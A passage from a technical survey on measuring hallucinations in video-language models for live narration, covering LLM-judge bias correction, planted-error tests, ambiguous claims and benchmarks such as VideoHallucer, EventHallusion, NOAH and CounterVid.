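Norman and colleagues found real cases close to this. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for repeatability, yet the order of the answers strongly affected their choices. Qwen 3 8B favoured one position about 69% of the time, while an unbiased judge's rate would be near 50%. This bias doesn't arise when a judge checks single claims, but other consistent biases do, such as accepting any claim that sounds like normal play.

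A better test is to edit the claim and check whether the verdict changes when it should. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) sets two conditions for a valid judge. Its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the meaning, and it should change after a small edit that alters the meaning. Judges that averaged 0.945 out of 1 on the first condition averaged only 0.319 on the second. For commentary, changing "Lind scores" to "Lind finds the net" should not affect the verdict, but changing it to "Lind hits the post" should reverse the verdict.

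Taking a vote among several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) therefore measures how far judges' errors coincide, separately from their accuracy. It also checks what happens when a program can't read a judge's reply. SoccerNarrate-Eval treats an unreadable reply as if the judge had found no event mentioned, so a judge that often broke the required format would make commentary seem to mention fewer events than it did.

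### Planting known errors

An evaluator can measure a judge's mistakes directly by giving it claims whose truth is already known.

1. Take claims from the system's own narration that two people have independently confirmed on the video.
2. Copy some of them and change one detail in each, such as the player, the type of event, the order or the time. Add some invented events, and keep the style of the original.
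3. Check that the video contradicts every altered claim. Changing "free kick" to "foul" may produce another true statement.
4. Mix the altered and unaltered claims, and give them to the judge one at a time in the format of the real evaluation.
5. Calculate the share of planted errors that the judge catches and the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. Do this for each type of claim as well as overall.

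The same approach works for recall. The evaluator deletes the sentence that reports an event, then checks whether the judge still counts that event as reported.

AI agents can do much of this work. To build VidHalLoc, Chen and colleagues used one set of agents to find and confirm a fact in the video, another to change one detail, and a final agent to check both versions against the video. This process produced about 41 usable samples an hour at 0.19 Australian dollars each, while human workers produced 24.5 an hour at 0.63 dollars each. People should still check a sample of the planted errors, because an AI agent may miss the same details as an AI judge.

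Human judges need this test too. Khedia and colleagues had a second reviewer check each annotation. This reviewer could see the original verdict and changed only 20 of 1,143, which doesn't show that two people working separately would have agreed as often.

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones, which usually sound plausible because the narrating model produced them from typical patterns. It helps to also have people check a random sample of real claims, including ones the judge accepted. If the judge catches far fewer real errors than planted ones, the evaluator should use the catch rate for real errors.

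### Correcting the measured error rate

Once the two rates are known, a short formula removes the judge's average bias. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the derivation. Let *e* be the true share of false claims, *c* the share of false claims that the judge catches, and *w* the share of true claims that it wrongly flags. The share of all claims that it flags, *f*, has two parts:

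- *f* = *c* × *e* + *w* × (1 − *e*)

Solving for *e* gives the corrected error rate:

- *e* = (*f* − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Suppose a judge flags 12% of claims, catches 80% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of true claims. The corrected error rate is (0.12 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.07 / 0.75, or about 9.3%. In 1,000 claims, that means about 93 are false and 907 are true. The judge catches about 75 of the false claims and wrongly flags about 45 of the true ones, which adds up to the 120 it flagged. The formula corrects the total but doesn't show which flags are wrong, so someone still has to check individual flags before calling them errors.

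The correction can be large. Suppose 10% of a system's claims are false, and Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 perform as they did on VidHalLoc. Gemini-3-Flash would flag about 10% of the claims and GPT-5 about 24%, mostly because GPT-5 rejected more true statements. After correction, both estimates would be 10%.

The corrected error rate is only as accurate as the estimates of the judge's two rates. If the judge in the first example caught 60% of real errors instead of 80%, the corrected error rate would be 12.7%. If it still caught 80% but wrongly flagged 8% of true claims instead of 5%, the corrected rate would be 5.6%. Small changes in the rate of wrongful flags have a large effect when most claims are true. If the formula gives a negative number, wrongful flags alone could account for everything the judge flagged, and the data can't distinguish the system's error rate from zero.

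*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction also becomes unreliable when a judge barely separates true claims from false ones. Suppose the judge catches 30% of errors and wrongly flags 25% of true claims. If it flags 27% of all claims in the narration, the corrected error rate is 40%, but if it flags 28%, the corrected rate is 60%.

The same paper notes that reusing one set of rates for several models assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. This assumption is doubtful for narration, because a judge may be accurate on plain statements but less accurate on a system that only hints at what happened. Each system should therefore have errors planted in its own narration. The rates may also vary within one dataset. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 hand-labelled pairs of review comments to correct a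 judge's decisions on 65,704 pairs, and acknowledges that this assumes constant rates throughout. It also included the uncertainty in both rates in its final margins of error, as any evaluator using the formula should.

### Claims on which careful people disagree

The formula assumes that every claim is either supported or not, but some claims are ambiguous. "Lind is down" might mean that he has fallen over or that he is injured. If he gets straight up again, the claim is true on the first reading and false on the second, so two careful people can disagree about it without either making a mistake.

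Koupaee, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?*, argue for a third label. They call a sentence ambiguous if it has more than one reasonable reading and the readings lead to different verdicts. Professional linguists examined 770 sentences from meeting summaries, and two experts settled the final labels. They judged 131 sentences, or 17%, to be ambiguous. Most fell into three groups:

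- **Unstated inference (29%).** The summary adds a step that the source only implies. In one example from a news summary, the source says that a boy's parents rescued him from a pit, and the summary says they "jumped in".
- **Meaning (29%).** A word or phrase can be understood in different ways, as when a summary calls a converted trawler a "fishing boat".
- **Context (34%).** The information is right, but its connection to the rest is unclear. In soccer, "that's his third foul" could refer to the half or the whole match.

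Removing the ambiguous sentences brought every automatic judge tested closer to the human labels. Some of a judge's apparent error may therefore come from forcing a yes-or-no answer on a sentence that doesn't have one.

The "ambiguous" label makes it easy for a judge to avoid hard decisions and partly protects a vague narrator from being marked wrong. A sensible rule is to allow it only if the reviewer can write down two readings, one that the record supports and one that it doesn't. If the camera's view was blocked, the claim is unverified rather than ambiguous. Koupaee and colleagues' annotators agreed fairly well on which sentences were ambiguous, with a kappa of about 0.73. Their best automatic method reached 71.4% accuracy when ambiguous and clear sentences counted equally, compared with 50% for guessing. That result used Llama 3, an old model, but people should still make the final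 decision for important claims.

Evaluators should exclude ambiguous claims from the planted-error test and the correction formula but include them in the published results. If reviewers find 8 unsupported and 12 ambiguous claims among 100, the evaluator can report an error rate of 8% if the ambiguous claims all count as correct and 20% if they all count as errors. For camera alerts, the higher figure is more appropriate.

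## Testing video-language models with questions

A judge can only score existing narration, but someone choosing a model to build on wants to know beforehand which candidate is least likely to invent events. Much of the published evidence on this comes from benchmarks that ask short questions about a clip. A good score shows that a model can tell whether a statement it is given is true, which is only part of a narrator's job.

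### Paired questions in VideoHallucer

*VideoHallucer* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses pairs of questions. Each pair has a basic question about something the video shows, to which the right answer is "yes", and a hallucinated question that changes or adds something, to which the right answer is "no". In one pair, for a cooking video about beef tacos, the basic question asks whether to drain off the fat and move the meat to a bowl. The hallucinated question asks whether to fill the shells and add toppings, a sensible step that isn't in the clip.

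As in VidHalLoc, the benchmark for judges, a model scores only if it answers both questions in a pair correctly, so one that always says "yes" gets zero. A model that ignores the video and says "yes" with probability *p* gets both right with probability *p* × (1 − *p*), which is highest at 25% when *p* is 50% and drops to 16% when *p* is 80%. In the 2024 tests, VideoChatGPT answered 92.8% of the basic questions correctly but only 10.4% of the hallucinated ones, and scored 6.4% overall.

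| Category | What the hallucinated question gets wrong | Videos | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object and relation | A person, an object or what one does to the other | 183 | 7 seconds |
| Temporal | When an event happens, which of two comes first, or which lasts longer | 165 | 34 seconds |
| Semantic detail | A count, some on-screen text or another detail of the scene | 400 | 14 seconds |
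| Extrinsic factual | It adds something true that the video doesn't show | 200 | 187 seconds |
| Extrinsic non-factual | It adds something false that the video doesn't show | The same 200 | 187 seconds |

Each category has 200 pairs. The last two share their basic questions, so there are 1,800 different questions in all.

In the 2024 results, which are now out of date, GPT-4o scored highest of the models at 53.3%, while three human volunteers averaged 85%. The volunteers' scores correlated only moderately with one another (0.557), so some questions are probably debatable.

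The extrinsic factual category is closest to a common fault in commentary, citing a season record that may be correct but has no support in the video. Gemini 1.5 Pro was much better at rejecting false additions than merely unsupported ones, getting 48.5% of the non-factual pairs right compared with 16.5% of the extrinsic factual pairs.

The object and relation category is less useful for evaluating narration. LLaVA-1.5, an image model given only the middle frame of each clip, scored 61.5%, higher than five of the six video models compared. Questions that can be answered from one still frame barely test whether a model followed the action.

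### Unusual events and confusable actions

*EventHallusion* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether models recognise what happens or assume something more common. It contains 711 questions about 400 mostly short videos. Some videos show an unusual event throughout, such as a car on a pedestrian crossing while people stand in the traffic lane. Others mix ordinary and unusual events, as when a woman on a paddleboard falls into the water. The rest show everyday events, but the question names a different everyday event that never happens.

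Zhang and colleagues mark each yes-or-no question separately, which protects less against bias than VideoHallucer's pairs do. The right answer to every misleading question is "no", so a model that always said "no" would get full marks on those questions. The task closest to narration uses the videos with unusual events. The model describes each video in detail, and GPT-4o judges whether the description matches the event.

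Li, Im and Fazli (2024) built *VidHalluc* from clips that models are likely to confuse. They used CLIP and SigLIP, programs that link pictures with text, to find pairs with similar content, then kept only the pairs that another program, DINOv2, rated as visually different. Many video-language models process frames with CLIP or something like it, so they may miss the difference. The benchmark has 5,002 videos, averaging about 25 seconds, and 9,295 questions. Models have to identify an action, put two actions in order, or say whether the scene changes and, if so, from where to where.

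Scores depended heavily on the question format. LLaVA-NeXT-Video scored 77.57% when it chose an action from four options but 26.60% on yes-or-no questions, where it had to be right about both clips in a pair. Guessing would score 25% in either format, so it doesn't explain the gap. Li and colleagues suggest that a list of options helps the model compare similar actions, but a narrator has no such list. In nearly half of the wrong answers about order, the models had detected only one of the two actions, which would be an omission in a commentary.

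*VideoHallu* (2025) uses synthetic videos to test whether models understand physics and common sense or have only learned which words tend to go with which pictures. It is less useful for choosing a model to narrate ordinary events.

### Clips with matched backgrounds

When two clips differ in many ways, it is hard to tell which difference caused a model's mistake. *No Place to Hide* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, June 2026) therefore uses generated pairs of videos with nearly the same background but a different action or object. A language model wrote a three-part story with a blank that could be filled in different ways, such as a woman choosing a dress or folding it. An image generator drew the opening picture, an editing program changed the foreground, and a video generator produced three five-second clips, each starting from the last frame of the one before. Some pairs consist of a video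 and its reverse, to test the order of events. Human reviewers checked the clips and the questions.

The resulting benchmark, VidPair-Halluc, has 1,000 pairs of videos and 11,523 questions. Its yes-or-no score combines how often a model answers a question correctly for both videos in a pair with how often it answers every question about a video correctly. Each video has two yes-or-no questions on average, so random guessing would score about 25%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 49.15%. GPT-5-mini (29.33%) and GPT-4o (26.97%) did little better than chance, and both scored lower than Qwen2.5-VL, a small open model (41.66%).

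People scored only 74.32%, so part of the difficulty may come from unclear clips or from the strict scoring. Generated video can also contain oddities that a broadcast would not. But the matched backgrounds are useful because they resemble sport, where the pitch and the shirts look the same during a foul and a fair tackle, so a model can't use the scenery to guess what happened.

### Scores published in 2026

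*Mitigating Video Hallucinations via Attention-Guided Representation Perturbation* (Cai, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) and *CounterVid* (Poppi, Uzkent and colleagues, 2026) both tested ways to reduce hallucination. The table gives their scores for the unmodified models. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-mini date from 2025, and their makers have since released stronger models, so these figures probably understate what the best models can do now.

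| Model | Benchmark and setting | Score (%) | People (%) | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | VidPair-Halluc, yes or no | 49.2 | 74.3 | June 2026 |
| GPT-5-mini | VidPair-Halluc, yes or no | 29.3 | 74.3 | June 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VidPair-Halluc, yes or no | 41.7 | 74.3 | June 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | VideoHallucer, all categories | 52.0 | 85.0 | October 2026 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | EventHallusion, questions and descriptions combined | 49.2 | Not given | October 2026 |
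| InternVL3-9B | VideoHallucer, all categories | 54.6 | 85.0 | 2026 |
| InternVL3-9B | VidHalluc, order of actions | 39.3 | 90.2 | 2026 |
| InternVL3-9B | VideoHallu, overall | 26.5 | Not given | 2026 |

Scores from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model on the same benchmark. On VideoHallucer, *Beneath the Scores* (Gong, Sun and Liu, 2026) reports 49.58% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Cai and colleagues report 51.96%, and Poppi and colleagues report 54.1%. On EventHallusion, the same model scores 49.23% in one paper and 70.1% in another, probably mostly because Cai and colleagues included the descriptions, which are much harder than the questions.

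Results also differ from one benchmark to another. In Poppi and colleagues' tests, InternVL3-9B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B were almost level on VideoHallucer (54.6% and 54.1%), but on VidHalluc's ordering questions they scored 39.3% and 82.7%. When Cai and colleagues applied their method to LLaVA-NeXT-Video, the model's EventHallusion score rose from 32.91% to 52.18%, while its VideoHallucer score fell slightly. An average across benchmarks would hide these differences, so a buyer will learn more from the test closest to the intended use.

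### What causes a wrong answer

*Beneath the Scores* (Gong et al., September 2026) divides video understanding into finding the right moment, seeing what is in it, and reasoning about it. Gong and colleagues tested three systems on 2,522 questions about 227 long videos, controlling which part of the video each system received. The median video lasted 26 minutes, and the evidence for an answer typically filled ten seconds. The experiment took 60,008 runs.

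| Part of the video supplied | EVA (%) | VideoMind (%) | Video-R1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right moment | 46.6 | 49.3 | 47.2 |
| The moment the system chose | 34.1 | 35.9 | Not applicable |
| The whole video | 27.0 | 34.8 | 33.3 |
| A random stretch as long as the right moment | 29.0 | 31.4 | 30.6 |

Supplying the right moment instead of a random one raised accuracy by 17 to 18 points. The choice didn't have to be precise, since a window eight times as long worked about equally well. Removing or replacing half the frames within the right moment changed accuracy by about five points at most. Gong and colleagues conclude that the main source of error is failing to find the right moment.

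Even with the right moment, however, all three systems answered more than half the questions incorrectly. The researchers didn't control the reasoning step, so the experiment can't show how many of the remaining errors came from poor reasoning and how many from poor vision.

Finding the right moment probably matters less in live narration, because a streaming model already has the latest seconds of video and doesn't need to search half an hour of it to report a goal. It matters more when the commentary refers back, for example to say that a player was booked in the first half. The finding that frames from elsewhere in the video did more harm than missing frames may apply more directly. A replay also shows the model real footage from another moment, so it may cause more false claims than a brief loss of picture.

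A model can answer correctly without detecting the evidence in the video. Gong and colleagues applied the checking method from *Dr.V* (2025) to 900 answers and found that 42% to 65% of correct answers, depending on the system, lacked enough support in the video. The true share may be lower, because the checker examines only a sample of frames, and on another dataset it flagged almost everything. *MM-THEBench* (2026), which examines models' written reasoning, reports hallucination rates below 15% for correct answers and above 30% for wrong ones. A question test doesn't penalize an invented detail if the final answer is right, but the audience would hear that detail in a commentary.

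### Answering compared with describing

A question such as "Did the referee show a yellow card?" tells a model what to look for, whereas a narrator has to notice the event without a hint, decide that it is worth mentioning and find the right words. *VMDT* (2025) observes that hallucination tests for video rely mainly on questions with false premises, but recognising a false statement is different from not producing one. A model might reject a false statement about a card when asked, yet make the same statement in commentary because a card often follows a hard tackle. It might also agree with a false suggestion that it would never have made itself.

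Several studies tested the same models with both questions and descriptions. Wang and colleagues report a positive correlation between their question scores and scores based on captions. In EventHallusion, the 11 models ranked similarly on questions and descriptions, with a rank correlation above 0.8. However, the scores were far apart. GPT-4o answered 91.93% of the questions correctly, but only 48.01% of its descriptions matched the event.

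Part of that gap comes from guessing, since random guesses are right half the time on yes-or-no questions but almost never produce a correct description. If a model knows the answer in a share *k* of cases and guesses at random in the rest, its accuracy *a* is *k* + (1 − *k*)/2, so *k* = 2*a* − 1. The table applies this correction to EventHallusion and to CounterVid, where Poppi and colleagues used several question formats on AI-generated clips. The EventHallusion rows exclude the misleading questions, which have no published description scores.

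| Test | Model | Yes or no (%) | Yes or no, guesses removed (%) | In the model's own words (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CounterVid: name the action | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.6 | 29.2 | 28.0 |
| CounterVid: name the action | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.2 | 56.4 | 55.1 |
| CounterVid: name the action | InternVL3-9B | 75.4 | 50.8 | 49.9 |
| EventHallusion: describe the video | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 75.2 | 50.5 | 43.4 |
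| EventHallusion: describe the video | GPT-4V | 71.3 | 42.7 | 14.6 |
| EventHallusion: describe the video | GPT-4o | 89.3 | 78.5 | 48.0 |

The correction is rough, because models don't guess "yes" and "no" equally often. In the CounterVid results, when the clip contained one action and the question asked what it was, all three models named it about as often as the corrected yes-or-no score would predict. When asked only to describe the video, they mentioned actions less often than that score would predict, and the gap was large for GPT-4o and GPT-4V. The closed models received eight frames per video, so a lack of frames probably doesn't explain the gap. They may have recognised events that they left out of their descriptions.

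EventHallusion's description score can't settle this because it mixes omissions with inventions. The judge checks for one event, so a description that leaves it out fails, but one that includes it and adds three invented events can pass. *GLaVE-Cap* (2025) hints that omissions make up the larger share. It scores captions instead of answers on VideoHallucer's semantic-detail clips. LLaVA-Video's captions got 94.5% on the hallucinated details but only 59.5% on the real ones, though a caption can avoid a false detail by not mentioning it.

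Describing events can also be easier than answering questions about them. On CounterVid's questions about the order of actions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B was right 70.3% of the time when answering in its own words and 57.8% of the time when answering yes or no. InternVL3-9B showed a similar difference. A model that does badly on questions about order might therefore still narrate events in the right order, although the free answers may have been marked more leniently.

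In the newer studies, models' rankings on questions predict their rankings on descriptions less well. Huang and colleagues tested 15 models and found a rank correlation of only about 0.54 between yes-or-no scores and description scores. Qwen2.5-VL scored well above GPT-5-mini on the questions but below it on descriptions (45.07% versus 49.33%).

Gong and colleagues compared five models on VideoHallucer and on ARGUS, a benchmark that measures hallucinations and omissions in free descriptions. Qwen2.5-VL-7B came first on VideoHallucer and had the best (lowest) hallucination score on ARGUS. EVA came last on VideoHallucer but second on ARGUS. It answered 88.25% of VideoHallucer's basic questions correctly but only 45.83% of the hallucinated ones, which suggests that it answers "yes" too readily. That habit sharply lowers a paired score but may have little effect on free descriptions, which don't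 involve yes-or-no questions. Five models are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two benchmarks use different videos.

The evidence supports using question scores to eliminate weak models, but a lead of a few points is a poor reason to choose one good model over another.

### What ready-made clips leave out

Most of these clips last under a minute, and someone chose each one because it shows something worth asking about. A match has long stretches when little happens, and driveway camera footage has far more. The models also receive the whole clip before they answer, so they can't claim that something has happened before it does, and their earlier mistakes don't feed back into the input as they do in a streaming model.

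Cutting a clip also fixes where the event falls within it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Relaxing Anchor-Frame Dominance for Mitigating Hallucinations in Video Large Language Models*, found that some models concentrate their attention on the same frame position in almost every video. For Video-LLaVA it was the first frame and for LLaVA-NeXT-Video the seventh, even when the researchers replaced that frame with a black image. Hiding the favoured frame inside LLaVA-NeXT-Video raised its VideoHallucer score from 27.12% to 29.29%, while hiding a random frame lowered it slightly. These are old, small models, and the effect on the score was modest. But if newer models have a similar bias, they may do better on clips with the action in a favoured position than on a stream, where an event passes through every position as the window moves.

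A buyer can test for much of this with a small set of clips from the intended setting, including quiet ones:

1. Give each candidate model the video at the speed and frame rate of the live system, and have it narrate before it receives any questions.
2. Check the narration's claims against the video.
3. Turn each false claim into a question, pair it with a true one about the same moment, and put both to the same model in a fresh session.

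If the model also accepts the false claim when asked, it has probably misread the video, and another model or more frames may help. If it rejects the false claim and accepts the true one, it can recognise the mistake when asked but still made it in its narration. A second check on each important claim before it goes out might then catch the error, if the system has time to run it.

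## Testing whether a model reports what it expects

When a model misreports an event, it often reports a more common event instead. A video-language model picks each word by its probability, which depends on both the frames and patterns in its training data, which researchers call language priors. After "Lind steps up to take the penalty", the usual continuation is a goal. If Lind shoots wide and the frames are unclear, this prior can outweigh them and lead the model to report a goal.

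Reporting what was expected instead of what happened is the most damaging kind of error in live narration, because the false claim is plausible and listeners have no reason to doubt it. It is also easy to miss in testing. If players score three out of four penalties, a system that always announces a goal will be right 75% of the time on ordinary footage without using the pictures. Pairing each scored penalty with a missed one, as VideoHallucer pairs its questions, would expose the error.

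Questions only partly expose the problem, because a model can sometimes answer correctly from expectation alone. Rawal, Shirkavand and colleagues (2025), in *ARGUS*, gave GPT-4o some of VideoHallucer's questions without the videos. It still got 32.5% of the pairs right, compared with 25% for guessing, and 61.3% in a category where the false question adds an untrue detail. False details are often unlikely, so a model can reject them without any evidence, whereas a request for a free description gives it no details to accept or reject.

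### Counting invented objects and events

An early measure of invented content, CHAIR, covers objects in still images. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined two versions:

- CHAIRi = invented objects / all objects mentioned
- CHAIRs = sentences with an invented object / all sentences

A program matches the words of a caption to 80 kinds of object and their synonyms. An object counts as present if either the image's labels or a human caption includes it. For a picture with no bench, one model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". One of the three objects the caption mentions is invented, so CHAIRi is 0.33 and CHAIRs is 1. The caption still got a CIDEr score of 0.87, higher than the 0.54 for another model's caption that didn't mention a bench.

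Between 7.4% and 17.7% of the captions contained an invented object, depending on the model. Those models are long obsolete, but the researchers also looked for the cause by training one program to predict objects from the image alone and another to predict each word from the words before it. In the caption "A plate of food with broccoli and a fork", the fork was invented. The image program's top predictions were a bowl, broccoli, a carrot and a dining table, while the text program's top prediction for the last word was "fork". Models that hallucinated more also made more errors that matched the text program's predictions.

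Training a captioning model to use typical wording could make it invent more objects. When researchers trained a model called TopDown to maximise CIDEr, a metric that rewards such wording, its score rose from 107.6 to 117.2, but the share of captions with an invented object also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%.

CHAIR depends on a fixed list of objects, and no such list exists for everything that can happen in a video. Later methods therefore compare the model's description with a human one. *Tarsier* (Wang, Yuan et al., 2024) introduced DREAM-1K, a set of 1,000 clips from films, animation, stock footage, YouTube and short-video apps. The clips average 8.9 seconds and 6.3 events, and every clip has at least one event that can't be identified from a single frame. ChatGPT extracts the events from each description and checks them against the other, which gives the model's precision and recall.

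*Building a Precise Video Language with Human-AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the human descriptions occasionally contain hallucinations, such as calling multicoloured hair "green", and frequently leave out obvious camera movements.

ARGUS scores sentences instead of events. It has 500 videos averaging 26 seconds, with human descriptions that average 477 words. GPT-4o classifies each of the model's sentences as a summary, a visual description or an action, then decides whether the human description supports it. An unsupported sentence costs one point. Each pair of supported actions in the wrong order costs 0.1, which penalises a model for giving the usual order of events instead of the real one. If *n* is the number of sentences and *d* the number of supported actions, the score is:

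- Hallucination cost = total penalty / [(*n* − *d*) + 0.1 × *d*(*d* − 1)/2]

Suppose a description has ten sentences. Four describe supported actions, two of them in the wrong order, and three other sentences are unsupported. The penalty is 3.1 and the denominator is 6 + 0.6, so the cost is 47%, although only 30% of the sentences are unsupported. Some unsupported sentences may also be true. A hallucination cost of 41%, the best result among 23 models, therefore doesn't mean that 41% of the content was false.

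That result came from Gemini 2.0 Flash. GPT-4o had a hallucination cost of 44% and the worst model 80%, though all of these models are now old. Rawal and colleagues also calculated an omission cost by reversing the roles of the two descriptions, and most models omitted more than they invented. One version of LLaVA-NeXT-Video had a hallucination cost of 45%, close to GPT-4o's, but an omission cost of 85%. In better models, errors about actions fell faster than errors about appearance, which is encouraging for commentary.

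General ability does not reliably predict these errors. Gong and colleagues found that EVA outperformed the other models they compared on two tests of long-video understanding but did poorly on two hallucination tests.

### Marking the invented words

A sentence can be wrong because of one or two words. *Hallucination Localization in Video Captioning* (Nakada, Saito and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a caption about a man playing the drums in a school. The video shows a woman, and nothing in it identifies the place. An annotator would mark "man" as contradictory (an intrinsic hallucination) and "in the school" as invented (an extrinsic one).

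Their dataset has 1,167 one-sentence captions by two video-language models. Annotators marked every wrong word or phrase, then changed or deleted as little as possible to correct the caption. The corrections show what the models reported in place of what happened. In one case, a model reported a cello when a man was playing a bassoon, a much less common instrument.

An evaluator can use corrections to a system's commentary to check whether it reports the expected result instead of the actual one. If a system reports 20% of missed penalties as goals but only 2% of scored penalties as misses, it is biased towards the usual result. A system that just had trouble following the ball would be more likely to make both mistakes at similar rates.

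People still need to do most of the error marking. The best automatic marker, a version of VideoLLaMA3 trained on captions with planted errors, marked 30.1% of the wrong passages exactly, and its marks overlapped with 45.6% of them. Because most words in a caption are right, the model could classify 78.5% of all words correctly before this training while finding only 1.6% of the wrong ones. Newer and larger models may do better.

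### NOAH: inserting a clip from another video

Counting the details a model invents doesn't show why it invented them. EventHallusion uses footage of rare events so that the usual answer is wrong, but its videos differ in many other ways too. For *NOAH*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead inserted a clip that doesn't belong into videos, to test whether models would keep the story coherent by leaving the clip out or inventing something to connect it with the rest. They call this tendency a narrative prior.

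They built the benchmark in three steps:

1. They chose 1,000 videos from ActivityNet-Captions, a collection with human descriptions of individual events. Each video had at least four events that didn't overlap. Gemini 2.0 Flash added visual detail to the descriptions.
2. For each video, they ranked clips from other videos by visual similarity and took the most similar, the middle one and the least similar. The clips lasted between 12.5% and 50% of the original video's length, so that a model sampling only a few frames would not skip them.
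3. They inserted each clip at the start, middle and end. This gave nine versions of every video and 9,000 in total, averaging 199 seconds and about six events.

Models describe each edited video, and GPT-4o compares the events in the description with the known ones. The main rates, averaged over all descriptions where necessary, are:

- Caption hallucination rate = descriptions with at least one invented event / all descriptions
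- Event hallucination rate = invented events / all events in the description
- Event omission rate = original events left out / all original events
- Inserted-event omission rate = inserted events left out / all inserted events

A caption omission rate also gives the share of descriptions that leave out at least one event. Suppose a video has five original events and one inserted event. A description reports four of the original events, invents one and leaves out the inserted event. Its event hallucination rate is 1/5, its event omission rate is 1/5, and its inserted-event omission rate is 1.

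The benchmark also has about 55,000 yes-or-no questions. Some ask whether the inserted event is present, and others ask whether it comes before or after a neighbouring event. A smaller set uses 306 handwritten events that would fit the story but never happen. Models get credit only if they answer paired questions consistently.

The table shows six of the 15 models that Lee and colleagues tested. All figures are percentages. Lower is better in the first four columns of figures, and higher is better in the last three.

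| Model | Descriptions with an invention | Events invented | Original events omitted | Inserted events omitted | Presence questions | Order questions | Plausible-event questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.2 | 9.7 | 15.3 | 19.1 | 68.6 | 59.7 | 66.8 |
| GPT-4o | 49.4 | 13.6 | 26.3 | 40.1 | 70.3 | 14.8 | 47.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 22.3 | 37.3 | 35.1 | 97.0 | 60.0 | 53.6 |
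| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 70.5 | 24.7 | 39.3 | 34.4 | 93.7 | 68.2 | 79.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 70.9 | 27.8 | 48.3 | 43.8 | 68.5 | 48.6 | 38.7 |
| Video-LLaVA | 76.6 | 52.4 | 78.2 | 85.9 | 29.0 | 3.9 | 27.6 |

According to the paper's text, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o hallucinate and omit nearly half of the events. In its table, nearly half of their descriptions contained an invention, but only 10% to 14% of the events in those descriptions were invented. Newer models have replaced both.

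Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 97.0% of the presence questions right but left the inserted event out of 35.1% of its descriptions. It could usually detect the event when a question named it, so many of these omissions probably weren't failures of vision.

When results were close, the choice of judge affected which model did better. Gemini 2.5 Flash had invented content in fewer descriptions than GPT-4o when GPT-4o was the judge, but GPT-4o had fewer (41.4% against 47.8%) when Gemini 2.0 Flash was the judge. The two judges' scores were still closely correlated across all the models and measures.

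### Did the models protect the story?

Eleven of the 15 models omitted the inserted event more often than the original events, as one would expect if models prefer coherent stories. The other four, including two Qwen models, omitted it less often.

Lee and colleagues also ran a more controlled test on three open models. Each model first described eight frames from the original video, then the same eight frames plus one from the inserted clip. The share of invented events rose from 48.3% to 52.3% for Video-LLaVA, from 46.3% to 47.9% for LLaVA-NeXT-Video, and from 24.9% to 26.6% for LLaVA-OneVision. The increases are small, and some of the new errors may be misdescriptions of the extra frame rather than attempts to connect it to the story.

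The evidence on omissions is harder to interpret. Video-LLaVA left out the inserted event in 80.8% of cases when it received the clip alone, and in 90.7% when the clip was part of the longer video. But it received eight frames of the clip in the first setup and only one in the second, so it had less visual information about the event. A fairer test would use the same number of frames from the clip both times.

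*ELV-Halluc* attributes some video hallucinations to a different cause, in which a model may interpret individual frames correctly but combine them into the wrong event. For example, a shot by Lind and a celebration from another part of the match might become "Lind scores". An evaluator can get some idea of the cause by checking whether the parts of a false claim appear in the footage. If the shot and the celebration both do, the model may have combined them wrongly. If nobody shot at all, expectation is the more likely cause.

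More frames often helped. When mPLUG-Owl3 received 64 frames instead of 8, its share of invented events fell from 36.7% to 21.5%, and the share of inserted events it omitted fell from 57.2% to 33.6%. LLaVA-NeXT-Video omitted about three-quarters of the inserted events however many frames it received. At eight frames, a model sees one every 25 seconds of an average NOAH video, whereas the live systems described earlier receive one or two every second. NOAH's results for models with few frames may therefore overstate the problem for live narration.

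### CounterVid: changing only the action

CounterVid keeps an event's surroundings the same and changes the action, whereas NOAH changes the surroundings. For each set of clips, Poppi and colleagues took one frame from a real video and had Claude propose several actions that could plausibly come next. An image editor drew how each action would end, and a video generator produced a clip of about three seconds leading to that ending. All the clips in a set start from the same frame, so a model that guesses from the scene will tend to give the same answer for all of them and get most of them wrong.

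Generated clips don't always show what they are supposed to. Ten people reviewed each of 300 samples and judged 87.8% of the labels correct, 6.8% ambiguous and 5.4% wrong. They rated the picture quality poor or very poor in 12.0% of cases. Poppi and colleagues acknowledge that visual flaws could also give models a clue to the answer.

The researchers then used similar clips for training. In some examples, the model learned to prefer a correct answer to a false one about the same clip. In others, the answer stayed the same and the clip changed, so the model learned to give the answer a lower probability when the video didn't support it. This training raised InternVL3-9B's average on CounterVid from 53.8% to 74.0%. On VidHalluc, another team's test, its score on questions about the order of actions rose from 39.3% to 88.8%.

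Most of the gain didn't depend on swapping the clips, since training only on correct and false answers had already brought the two scores to 72.0% and 83.5%. The model's score on VideoHallu fell slightly, from 26.5% to 25.7%. The training clearly reduced some errors about actions and order, but not hallucination in general.

### How well models anticipate events

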